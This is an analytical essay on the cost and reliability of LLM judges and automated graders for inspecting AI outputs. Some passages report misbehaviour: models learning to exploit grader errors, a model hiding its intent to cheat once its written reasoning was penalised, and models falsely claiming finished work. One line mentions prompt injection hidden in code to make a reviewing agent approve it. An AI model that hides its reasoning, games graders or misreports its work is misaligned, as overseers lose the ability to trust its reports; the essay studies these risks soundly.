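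Some users look for weaknesses in AI systems on purpose, as people rarely do with defects in bolts. If one request in a million triggers a dangerous answer, a random sample of ordinary requests will almost certainly miss it. Someone who discovers that request can send it thousands of times, and last month's measured failure rate is then no longer a reliable estimate of the current one.

Software files also depend on one another more than most items in a lot do, so one defective file can crash a whole program, whereas a defective lamp affects only its buyer. The translation of Bun produced 1,448 files by much the same process, which makes them a reasonable lot. If each of the 19 known regressions was in a different file, an inspector who read 170 random files and missed nothing would have found about two regressions on average. The lot would probably have passed under Dodge and Romig's plan,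 with about 17 regressions still in the program.

A fault in a popular model is present in every copy. Suppose 1,000 hospitals use the same model, and it gives bad advice about a rare combination of drugs that each hospital sees about once a year. A hospital that checks 1% of outputs would catch the error about once a century on average, even though the model makes it almost three times a day across all the hospitals. If the hospitals pooled their samples, they would catch it about ten times a year on average, and the developer could then correct it for all of them.

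## How automated graders work and what a check costs

Sampling leaves nearly all outputs unread. An automated grader could read every one, and premise (A) of the counterargument is that it could do so cheaply. This is true of simple programs, since checking that a form has a valid date costs almost nothing. LLM judges can grade work that has no single right answer, but AI companies charge for everything these models read and write.

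### Grading one answer

Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, grade physics exams at the University of Central Florida. One question described two frictionless water slides of the same height, one straight and one curved, and asked how a swimmer's speed at the bottom would compare. Students explained their reasoning in words. For each answer, GPT-4o received the question, the student's text, some instructions and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. The rubric gave one point for each of these:

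- naming conservation of energy or an equivalent principle
- giving a reason why it applies, such as the lack of friction
- saying that potential energy turns into kinetic energy, or the equivalent

For each criterion, GPT-4o wrote a comparison with the student's answer, then gave a 1 or a 0. A student who wrote only that energy is conserved, so the speeds are equal, would presumably get one point out of three. Because a model's verdict can change from run to run, Chen and Wan graded every answer five times and kept the most common result. They also tested a rule that sent an answer to an instructor when its five results varied too much.

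*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of using LLMs to compare chatbots on open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog, where there is no correct answer for a program to match. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The judge can also be given a reference solution with either method. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and human experts picked the same winner 85% of the time, while two humans did so 81% of the time.

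The number of checks depends on the grading format. Scoring 100 answers takes 100 checks, but comparing each answer with every other takes 4,950. A judge may favour whichever answer it reads first, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a win only if both verdicts agreed. Doing this for all 100 answers would take 9,900 checks. A comparison also doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough to use, so inspection usually requires scoring each answer separately or checking it against yes-or-no criteria.

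Someone then has to decide which scores are good enough. A stricter pass mark catches more defects but also flags more good outputs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, give a formula for this decision. They trained the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and wanted it to report a possible bug only if the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

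chance it is right × cost it saves > cost of checking it + chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an unreported bug would cost $200 later, a developer spends $20 of time checking each report, and a false alarm does another $10 of harm by making developers less willing to read the next report. A report is then worth making if it has more than a one-in-seven chance of being right. If the bug would cost only $15, even a report that is sure to be right loses $5.

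### Judges that investigate

An ordinary LLM judge can assess only what it is given. If an agent writes that it has fixed a bug and that all the tests pass, the judge can only assess whether that sounds plausible. A judge that is itself an agent can open the files and run the tests. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a judge as choosing a check, carrying it out, adding the result to its evidence and deciding what to check next. To verify a drug dose, for example, it might look up the drug's current prescribing information. It gives a verdict when it has enough evidence or reaches a fixed limit.

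Among 34 tool-using judges that You et al. examined, running code and searching for information were the most common methods. Some judges follow a set sequence of checks, so their cost is fairly predictable. Others choose each check based on the last result, so a confusing case can cost much more than a clear one.

OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* shows developers how to set up an automated code reviewer. The model receives instructions to review another engineer's change, focusing on matters such as correctness and performance. It returns its findings in a fixed format so that another program can turn them into comments on the relevant lines. Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could read the whole codebase and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the changed lines.

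### What one check costs

AI companies charge by the token, a word or part of a word. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. The cost of checking an output is therefore:

number of checks × (tokens read × price per token read + tokens written × price per token written)

Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model, at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, costs $0.10 and $0.50. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at the same prices as Fable. OpenAI has listed its small model, GPT-6 Luna, at the same prices as Haiku.

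Suppose a judge reads 1,500 tokens to grade a short answer, including the rubric and instructions, and writes 300. With Fable, the reading and the writing cost 1.2 cents each. For a long job, suppose an agent's full record of its work is 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, and a judge reads it once and writes 5,000 tokens. An investigating judge might instead take 40 steps, writing 500 tokens and getting back 2,000 tokens of results at each step. The table compares these costs with those of an expert who costs $60 an hour, spends three minutes on a short answer and reads the long record at 250 words a minute.

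| Check | Haiku 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, once | $0.0003 | $0.024 | $3 |
| Short answer, five times | $0.0015 | $0.12 | $15 |
| Long record, one reading | $0.11 | $1.80 | $600 |
| Long record, 40-step investigation | $0.72 | $5.71 | Over $600 |

The investigation costs more than one reading mainly because the judge reprocesses the whole record at every step, nearly 10 million tokens in all. Anthropic charges Fable users only $0.20 per million tokens for text that the model has recently processed and stored. Without that discount, the investigation would cost about $80. Ten web searches would add ten cents.

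The company that produces 100,000 outputs a day could check each one once for $30 a day with Haiku or $2,400 with Fable. Its 625 human reviewers would cost $300,000 a day. These figures assume my invented token counts are roughly right, and a judge that reasons at length costs more. If Fable wrote 3,000 tokens before its verdict, each short check would cost about 13 cents, and human review would still cost more than 20 times as much.

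### Grading students' work

In Chen and Wan's study, grading 100 student answers five times each and writing feedback for the students cost about $5. Curtis reports in *Artificial Intelligence Makes the Grade* that an instructor typically takes two or three hours to grade that many. At $60 an hour, that time would cost $120 to $180.

That comparison leaves out the human review that Chen and Wan recommend. Their rule sent 10 to 15% of the answers to an instructor. Curtis says reviewing them would take 15 to 20 minutes, or $15 to $20 at the same rate. The instructor would account for at least three quarters of the total cost, so making the machine free would save only another $5. The review would catch only about 40% of the potentially wrong grades, meaning those where GPT-4o disagreed with both human graders.

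The study covers students' short answers to three questions from an introductory course, not AI outputs, and the instructors already knew how to solve the problems. A legal memo written by an AI could take far more work to check, so the same saving may not apply.

### Three meanings of cheaper

"Machine checking is getting cheaper" could mean that each check costs less, that checking costs less relative to producing the output, or that the total bill is falling. The evidence is different for each.

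Running the same check now costs less than it used to. Anthropic earlier listed Haiku 4.5, the previous version of its small model, at $1 and $5 per million tokens, ten times the price of Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the price of its larger model fell by 20% from one version to the next. But people often respond to lower prices by running more demanding checks. Moving from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2 would raise the cost of the short check from 0.3 cents to 2.4 cents, despite both price cuts.

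The cost of checking relative to producing matters more for the collapse argument than the absolute cost of checking. Monperrus argues in the shorter essay that "the checker should live in the same technological space as the producer." Suppose a company uses the same model to write and check its outputs, and checking uses a tenth as much computing. If output grows by 30% a year, both bills grow by 30%. If the model's price halves, both bills halve. In both cases checking still costs a tenth as much as production, so a company that can afford more output can also afford to check it if it budgets an extra 10%.

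Automated grading removes the mismatch in growth rates that worried Naito. The company buys review capacity the same way it buys output, so that capacity no longer depends on how many people it can hire. With human checking, if an output becomes ten times cheaper to produce but still costs $3 to check, the cost of checking relative to producing rises tenfold.

A steady fraction never reaches zero, though, and it may not be small. A cheaper judge would reduce it, but a weaker model might miss a stronger one's mistakes. The fraction also depends on how much computing a good check needs. Trębacz and colleagues tested this by varying how much computing a reviewer could use to find code problems that people had already confirmed. With a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems. More computing mainly reduced false alarms. But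 limiting the computing reduced detection more on AI-written code than on human-written code, and the test couldn't count problems that nobody had already found.

Grading is more expensive relative to production in PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce machine-learning research. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an analysis linked to the AI evaluation group EvalEval Coalition, reports that one attempt by o1, an older OpenAI model, costs $400 in model fees. Grading it costs $66 with the smaller o3-mini, or about $830 with o1 itself, so a judge as capable as the producer would cost about twice as much as production. The grading is unusually detailed, with about 416 criteria per paper, but complex work may well need that much checking.

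Total spending on checks can rise even if each check gets cheaper. If the price of a check halves while volume triples, spending goes up by 50%. Companies may also check each output more often because they can afford to.

Hugging Face reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs with nine models and nine sets of tasks. Running everything eight times to measure reliability would cost roughly $320,000. Simple question-and-answer tests can often shrink by a factor of 100 or more and still rank models in nearly the same order, but agent tests can shrink only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that larger security tests use so much computing that some are becoming too expensive to build.

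These bills cover more than inspection. Much of the money pays for agents to attempt the tasks, whereas in ordinary inspection the output already exists. For PaperBench, the attempts account for about $8,000 of the $9,500 total and grading with o3-mini for about $1,300. The cost of an attempt becomes relevant when a check requires redoing the work. In The Well, a collection of tests for scientific machine learning, one training run takes 12 hours on one high-end chip, and a full evaluation of a new model design requires 80 such runs.

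### Rubrics and upkeep

Setting up an LLM judge and keeping it useful takes work that the price per token doesn't include. hamel.dev's *Should I build automated evaluators for every failure mode I find?* (2025) says a judge needs at least 100 examples labelled by people, weekly maintenance, and coordination between developers, managers and subject experts. The post recommends trying simple checks in code first and saving LLM judges for problems that better instructions to the original model haven't fixed.

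Chen and Wan improved GPT-4o's grading by examining its mistakes and adding explanations to the rubric. On one question, GPT-4o had marked some students down for leaving out a form of energy that was zero anyway. With the added explanations, the share of answers on which it disagreed with both human graders fell from 21.7% to 9.6%. On another question, explanations that instructors had written in advance seemed to make grading worse, and looking at the model's actual mistakes produced better ones.

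Suppose a judge costs $5,000 to set up and needs two hours a week from an expert paid $60 an hour. The first year then costs $11,240, not counting the checks themselves. Compared with a person who costs $3 per check, a Fable judge saves money only after about 3,800 short answers, a number a small office might never reach. For the company with 100,000 outputs a day, the fixed cost adds only about 0.03 cents per check, though that is as much as the Haiku check itself costs.

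Upkeep, like sampling, grows mainly with the variety of work. If the company had 40 kinds of output and each needed its own judge, spending two hours a week on each judge would cost about $250,000 a year. That may be affordable, but premise (C) requires that this human effort not keep growing as the company finds new uses for AI.

### Should machines take over?

Monperrus argues that mandatory human review of routine code is no longer worth its cost. A human review costs about as much as before, but as agents catch more defects, fewer remain for a person to find. Eventually the extra defects people catch are worth less than the time they spend reviewing.

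Whether software teams have reached that point depends on numbers that Monperrus doesn't provide. Suppose a human review costs $20, one change in 100 still has a defect after an agent's review, and a person would catch half of these defects. People then catch one extra defect for every 200 reviews, at a cost of $4,000. That is too much to spend on fixing a misplaced button but very little for preventing a failure in a payment system. If the agent left only one defect in 1,000 changes and people still caught half, each catch would cost $40,000.

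Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new system designs and regulated code that a named person must answer for. People would also handle changes that depend on requirements the agent hasn't been given. For routine work, agents would check quality and style and write the explanations from which colleagues now learn about each other's code. Monperrus concedes that teams would lose some informal conversation and need to replace it, for instance with pair programming.

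Monperrus overstates some advantages of agent reviews by describing them as instantaneous and deterministic. An investigation takes time, and the same input can give different results, which is why Chen and Wan repeated their grading. Machine review also creates a new security risk, because an attacker could hide instructions in code that tell the reviewing agent to approve it. Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence. Extra checks to reduce these problems would increase the cost, though probably not to that of a human review.

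OpenAI uses Codex to review every proposed change to its internal code, and by October 2025 Codex was also reviewing more than 100,000 outside changes a day. Trębacz and colleagues accept a somewhat lower detection rate in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They also report that accepted code less often needed a later bug fix, but give no figure.

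Unlike Monperrus, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* presents the reviewer as a support for human judgment and warns against treating a clean review as a guarantee. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz (2025) says that some people already rely on it that way. Because the same model writes and reviews code, it might also learn to write code that avoids its own objections. The team has so far seen no sign that this is seriously weakening review, though its evidence is indirect. When Codex comments on code it wrote, authors make a change in response to 46% of the comments, compared with 53% for human-written code.

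Every comment also takes human time to consider. Codex comments on 36% of the changes it wrote entirely by itself. If a developer spends five minutes on each change with a comment, 1,000 changes require 30 hours. Reading all 1,000 at 20 minutes each would take 333 hours, so the saving is large, but the time required still grows with volume. Some comments take much longer. Trębacz describes several comments that looked wrong at first and proved correct only after an hour of investigation.

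## How often automated graders are right

A quick check is useful only if its verdict is usually right, which is premise (B) of the counterargument. Researchers normally test this by measuring agreement, or how often the grader's verdicts match human labels. Human labels are the verdicts of people who have judged the same outputs carefully.

### What agreement measures

A useless grader can still agree with careful reviewers most of the time. In the office with 10,000 reports, 500 of them defective, a program that passes everything agrees with the reviewers on 95% of the reports and catches no defects. Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the detection rate and the share of good outputs that the grader passes. The program's detection rate is 0% and it passes 100% of the good reports, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

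Ratings on a scale can mislead in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an LLM judge that rated software from 1 to 5 and was off by 0.96 points on average. A change to its instructions then stopped it from giving ratings, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 every time. The average error fell to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s.

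Human labels are themselves sometimes wrong. Suppose every output is either good or defective, a person judges it correctly with probability h, the grader does so with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a × h + (1 − a) × (1 − h)

If people are right 90% of the time, even a perfect grader agrees with a person only 90% of the time, and two people agree with each other only 82% of the time. Agreement between people is therefore a better standard for a grader than 100% agreement.

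On these assumptions, the agreement rates that Zheng and colleagues found (85% between GPT-4 and experts, 81% between two humans) would mean that each person was right about 89% of the time and GPT-4 about 94%. But if GPT-4 and the experts share a bias, such as favoring long answers, they will agree on some wrong verdicts and the formula will overstate GPT-4's accuracy. The formula also assumes that there is a right answer, which may not be true when graders compare two travel blogs.

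### Errors that judges notice and errors they miss

A judge can do well overall but badly on one kind of error. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested this with questions from fields such as medicine, law and mathematics. For each question, GPT-4o wrote a correct explanation and one with a single planted error, which was an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or an omitted important qualification. Seven LLM judges then had to pick the better explanation.

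On the full set of 2,092 pairs, most judges scored above 90% on most measures. Li and colleagues also made a harder set of 139 pairs with subtler errors. These are the results for four of the judges, where guessing would score 50%:

| Judge | All pairs | Invented facts | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 81% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 67% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 56% | 57% |
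| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 27% | 52% |

The best judge overall usually preferred the explanation that left something out. Only 30 pairs tested omissions, so the differences between judges on those pairs may be luck, but none of the seven judges scored above 57%. An omission, unlike an invented fact, leaves nothing in the text for a judge to question. That could matter a great deal in legal work, where a contract summary may read well even though it leaves out an exception.

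All seven judges date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do better. Among the best results, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response 93.5% of the time on the reasoning questions in JudgeBench, an existing test with objectively correct answers. But scores fell on a version of JudgeBench with misleading cues added, by an average of 11 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 47 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

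Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, studied such cues in more detail. Their test, JudgeBiasBench, takes pairs of answers that people have already compared and adds one of twelve features that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as extra length, attractive formatting or a confident tone. The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong. Across 18 judges, it ranged from 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 42% for a small model trained specifically to judge.

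The 10% figure makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet look worse than it was. The added features turned 384 of its correct verdicts wrong but 291 of its wrong verdicts correct, so its accuracy fell only from 83.9% to 81.8%. Much of the change was probably random variation. GPT-3.5, a much older model, lost 1,087 correct verdicts and gained 118, so its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not reliably predict how often these cues would change its correct verdicts. Two of the judges were about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but irrelevant features reversed 11% of one judge's correct verdicts and 23% of the other's.

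### The same verdict for different reasons

Repeating a check shows whether a judge is consistent. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, had four LLM judges check whether AI-written performance reviews and career statements followed their instructions. Each judge assessed all 320 texts 90 times. The yes-or-no verdicts matched more than 99% of the time.

The judges' reasons were much less stable. When the instruction was to keep a performance review within 200 words, a judge gave its most common word count in only 19% of runs on average. A judge might pass the same text twice but count 185 words in one run and 192 in the next, so at least one count must be wrong. Shergadwala recommends leaving such checks to ordinary code, which can count words exactly.

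It is less worrying that a judge gives different reasons on different runs when a question has several good answers. A judge that calls a career statement "action-oriented" might cite the word "transform" in one run and "lead" in another, and both could be fair examples. Shergadwala measured consistency, so the study doesn't show how many verdicts were wrong, but it does show that repeating a check may add little. Keeping the most common of several verdicts, as Chen and Wan did, removes random errors but can't correct a mistake that the model makes every time.

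### What the judge gets to see

The documents a judge receives can matter more than which model is used as the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an AI system that searched for the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages it had found did not give one. A judge that received only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also received the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

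Kumar and colleagues tested three automated judges on 1,100 claims that people had checked against source documents. The judges' balanced accuracy was between 57% and 59% without the documents, barely better than guessing, and between 78% and 80% with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but was almost no more accurate without the documents.

Even with the documents, these judges were far from perfect. One had a false alarm rate of 15%, which implies a detection rate of a little over 70%. Suppose the company that produces 100,000 outputs a day used a judge with those rates, and 5% of its outputs were defective. The judge would catch about 3,600 of the 5,000 defective outputs and miss 1,400. It would also flag 14,250 good ones, so about four out of five flags would be false alarms. Checking the flagged outputs at three minutes each would take about 112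 reviewers, compared with 625 to check every output, but the 1,400 missed defects would still go out every day.

More information can also make a judge worse. In a test on news summaries by Kumar and colleagues, the judge wrongly flagged 80% of correct sentences when it was given only the summary, and 31% when it was also given the original article. When they added a good human-written summary, the rate rose to 70%, apparently because the judge flagged true sentences that the human summary didn't include.

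Giving an automated judge the correct answer helped on questions that had only one. On factual questions, a judge with the correct answer reached a balanced accuracy of 92%, among the best results in the study, compared with 85% for a judge with the supporting text. But an office that already has the correct answers to all its questions has little need for AI to answer them.

The finding that judges need to see the source is well supported, since the documents helped in all eleven collections of claims. Kumar and colleagues' theory of why they help has weaker support. Of the predictions they wrote down in advance, they tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set.

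### Expert work

Human disagreement is a bigger problem when the work requires professional judgment. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 questions about realistic decisions for European executives, and six AI models answered them. Two experts graded each answer, which took more than 4,000 hours in all. An LLM judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro, then graded the same answers.

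The automated judge agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with each other. The judge and an expert put a pair of answers in the same order 74 to 76% of the time, compared with about 67 to 72% for two experts, depending on the grading method. These percentages are converted from the study's rank correlations and ignore ties.

Arnal and colleagues don't accept this as evidence that the judge can replace experts. They attribute the higher agreement to the judge's more extreme scores. It rated the best model 4.54 out of 5, where the experts gave 4.14, and the worst 2.72, where the experts gave 3.04. But stretching a scale doesn't by itself change the order of the answers, so the judge may also have been more consistent than individual experts.

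The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, so it worked very well for deciding which model is best. But inspection depends on the scores themselves. The judge credited GPT-5.5 with 51% of the items on the experts' checklists of what a good answer should include, while the experts credited it with 58%. If the pass mark were 55%, the average GPT-5.5 answer would pass on the experts' scores and fail on the judge's.

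Judging research proposals seems harder still. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models, given two AI safety research proposals, could tell which one experienced researchers would prefer. An earlier Claude model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a preference only if a researcher felt strongly confident about it and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five.

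Discussion and filtering raised researchers' agreement from an estimated 53%, hardly better than chance, to 68% for confident preferences after discussion and 77% for the final 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol matched it close to 50% of the time, despite being among the best models at other work.

With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have done no better than guessing. It did better on the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different questions, getting 69% right. That seems to leave only about four correct among the 18 pairs in which both proposals addressed the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on those pairs models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question.

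A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither side had a fair chance, because the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and Fable 5 used little computing and no web search. The objection may well be right. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see which work, so the test shows whether a model's judgments match researchers' preferences, but not whether those preferences are correct.

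### Graders that make the same mistakes

If one grader misses some defects, the obvious remedy is to add another. Suppose each of two graders misses 10% of defects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same defect only 1% of the time. In general, if each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is r, then:

share that both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 5.5%. The table applies the formula to the 500 defective reports in the office:

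| Correlation | Share of defects both graders miss | Defective reports that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 16 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 28 |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 39 |
| 1 | 10% | 50 |

With one grader, 50 defective reports get through. Adding a second grader whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first's reduces that number to 28. An office that assumes the two graders' errors are independent will expect only 5 to get through.

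This is a modest version of the false confidence that Catalini, Hui and Wu warn about. They are right that agreement between two AI systems is weaker evidence than it looks. But the second check can still help, unless the systems make exactly the same mistakes or people relax enough to cancel out the benefit.

Making both graders more accurate doesn't stop them from missing the same defects. If each grader misses a share p of defects and their misses have correlation r, the second grader misses p + r(1 − p) of the defects that the first misses. At a correlation of 0.5, that is 55% when p is 10% and 50.5% when p is 1%. Unless the correlation falls, the second grader can't catch more than half of the defects the first misses, however accurate both become.

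AI models seem to make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities grow, and that LLM judges favour models that resemble them.

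The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula requires the rate at which both are wrong, so the figure can't be used in it directly. The figure also comes from models answering questions, which is a different task from grading. To find the right number for its own graders, an office would need human labels for defects that at least one grader missed, and those are the hardest defects to collect.

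### Training against a grader

A grader's accuracy can also depend on whether a company uses it only to check finished outputs or also to train a model. A model trained to score well with the grader will learn whatever raises its score, including ways to exploit the grader's mistakes.

Suppose a grader wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. If a model writes 100 bad answers and the grader's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Training can involve a huge number of attempts and reinforces those that score well, so the model can learn to regularly produce the kind of bad answer that the grader wrongly passes. Wahi saw this happen with programs that rewrote an AI system's instructions to raise its score, and concluded that such a search moves towards the grader's errors instead of averaging them out.

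In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when the reasoning it wrote before answering revealed that it meant to cheat. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Anyone who checked only the written reasoning would have thought the training had worked much better than it had. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against strong training pressure on models' written reasoning.

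A bad grader can do harm even without training, if a model revises its work in response to the grader's comments. Kumar and colleagues had models write answers that followed specific instructions, then revise them. A program checked how many of the instructions each revised answer followed:

| What the model received before revising | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the first draft) | 84% |
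| Comments from a judge that couldn't see the instructions | 70% |
| A request to revise, with no comments | 87% |
| An exact list of the instructions it had failed to follow | 90% |

When the judge couldn't see the task, its comments made the answers worse than they were with no judge, and each further round of comments made them worse still. Few companies would hide the whole task from a judge, but many judges see a user's request without the company's own rules for the system. In a test of that arrangement, the comments did almost as much damage.

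### Research that is hard to check

All these problems are more serious when nobody can tell whether the final result is right. Some AI companies hope to have AI agents do much of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that such research could make a dangerous system look safe even if the agents doing it have no intention of deceiving anyone. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They give four main reasons why people might miss errors in the agents' work:

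- Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people are least likely to notice.
- Agents may make strange mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. An agent might, for example, give a test file a name that tells the model it is being tested.
- The agents may eventually rely on arguments that people can't follow.
- Agents built from the same model and data may repeat one another's errors.

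The paper also mentions the volume of research, because a larger body of evidence has more hidden connections between its parts. Suppose three safety tests would each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that all three rest on the same false assumption and are worthless, that chance rises to about 5%. Treating the tests as independent would then make the overall conclusion far too confident, even if each study reported its own result correctly.

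Human researchers also make mistakes and share assumptions, and science usually corrects them when later experiments fail. Bowkis and colleagues reply that relying on this is too risky for alignment, since the failed experiment might be the release of a dangerous system. Their argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. They cite evidence that current models sometimes cheat or overstate their work, such as a report that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts. They acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, and their evidence doesn't measure how often the errors get past a careful reviewer.

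Some alignment research is easier to check. Anthropic built automated researchers that train models to stop specific kinds of bad behaviour, and argues that this is comparatively safe because an objective test shows whether a fix works. The paper on that project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), says that its tests are only proxies for how a model behaves in real use, and that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. A fix could also damage abilities that the researchers didn't measure.

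### Whether better models solve the problem

The best reply to these findings is that graders are also AI models, so they should improve along with the models they grade. Many of the graders in these studies are already out of date. Zhou and colleagues' results support this reply, since irrelevant features harmed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's grading far less than GPT-3.5's, and models that reasoned before answering generally did better.

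Some problems have little to do with a model's general ability. A better judge still can't compare an answer with a document it hasn't seen. Results from Baig and colleagues also suggest that a model can become excellent at writing software without becoming much better at choosing research projects.

Shared mistakes also limit the benefit, but they don't cancel it. Suppose a company uses the same model to write and grade its outputs. The formula for two graders can describe this too, if p is both the chance that the model gets an output wrong and the chance that it misjudges one. At an error rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% of outputs are defective and get past the grader. Now suppose a better model has an error rate of 1%, but its writing and grading mistakes are more closely correlated, at 0.8. The grader catches only about a fifth of the defects, but just 0.8% of outputs are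 defective and get past it.

The company would then need to produce almost seven times as many outputs before it released as many undetected defects as it used to. At 30% annual growth, that would take a little over seven years, and by then the company would probably have another, better model. This assumes the company keeps giving the model the same kind of work. If it uses the better model for tasks the old one couldn't attempt, such as planning research, the error rate may not fall at all, and it will be harder to tell whether it has.

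## How many human judgments an automated grader still needs

An automated grader can grade every output, but someone has to find out how often the grader is wrong. Premise (C) of the counterargument is that the human effort this takes does not grow with the number of outputs.

### Correcting a pass rate

The judge from the previous section catches 70% of defective outputs and wrongly flags 15% of good ones. If 5% of the company's 100,000 daily outputs are defective, it flags 17.75% of all outputs, more than three times the true defect rate. If the AI improves until only 2% are defective, the judge still flags 16.1%. A manager who watched only the share flagged would hardly notice that defects had fallen by more than half.

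A judge can also report too few failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions, reports that one judge detected about 20% of failure patterns. Even when such a judge flags almost nothing, there may be many failures.

An office that knows both error rates can undo the distortion with the correction it used for its human reviewer:

true defect rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

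For the first judge this gives (17.75 − 15)/(70 − 15), or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

With this method, a few human labels can correct many machine verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. It measured the model's error rates on 164 human-labeled pairs and used them to correct the verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The labeled pairs all involved AI reviews, so the study had to assume that the error rates also held for pairs of human reviews.

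The correction is sensitive to mistakes in the error rates. If the office thinks the first judge's false alarm rate is 14% instead of 15%, its estimate of the defect rate rises from 5% to 6.7%. Measuring that false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 4,900 labels on good outputs, while measuring the defect rate without a judge takes only 1,825. The correction therefore saves work mainly when the office can reuse the same error rates.

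Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when someone reuses a judge's error rates for a different model. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and Gemma outscored Qwen by 4.8 percentage points. The judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. When both models' results were corrected with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to trail by 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other, and the confidence intervals excluded a tie. Using separate labels for each model with the method described next put Gemma ahead again but overstated its lead.

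### Labelling a random sample

Prediction-powered inference doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates in advance. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) credits the method to a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Suppose the company now has a better judge that catches 90% of defects and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs.

1. The judge grades all 100,000 outputs and flags 5.45% of them.
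2. People label 1,000 outputs, picked at random, and find that 58 (5.8%) are defective.
3. The judge flagged 61 of the same 1,000 (6.1%), so it overstated the defect rate by 0.3 percentage points.
4. Subtracting 0.3 from 5.45 gives a corrected rate of 5.15%.

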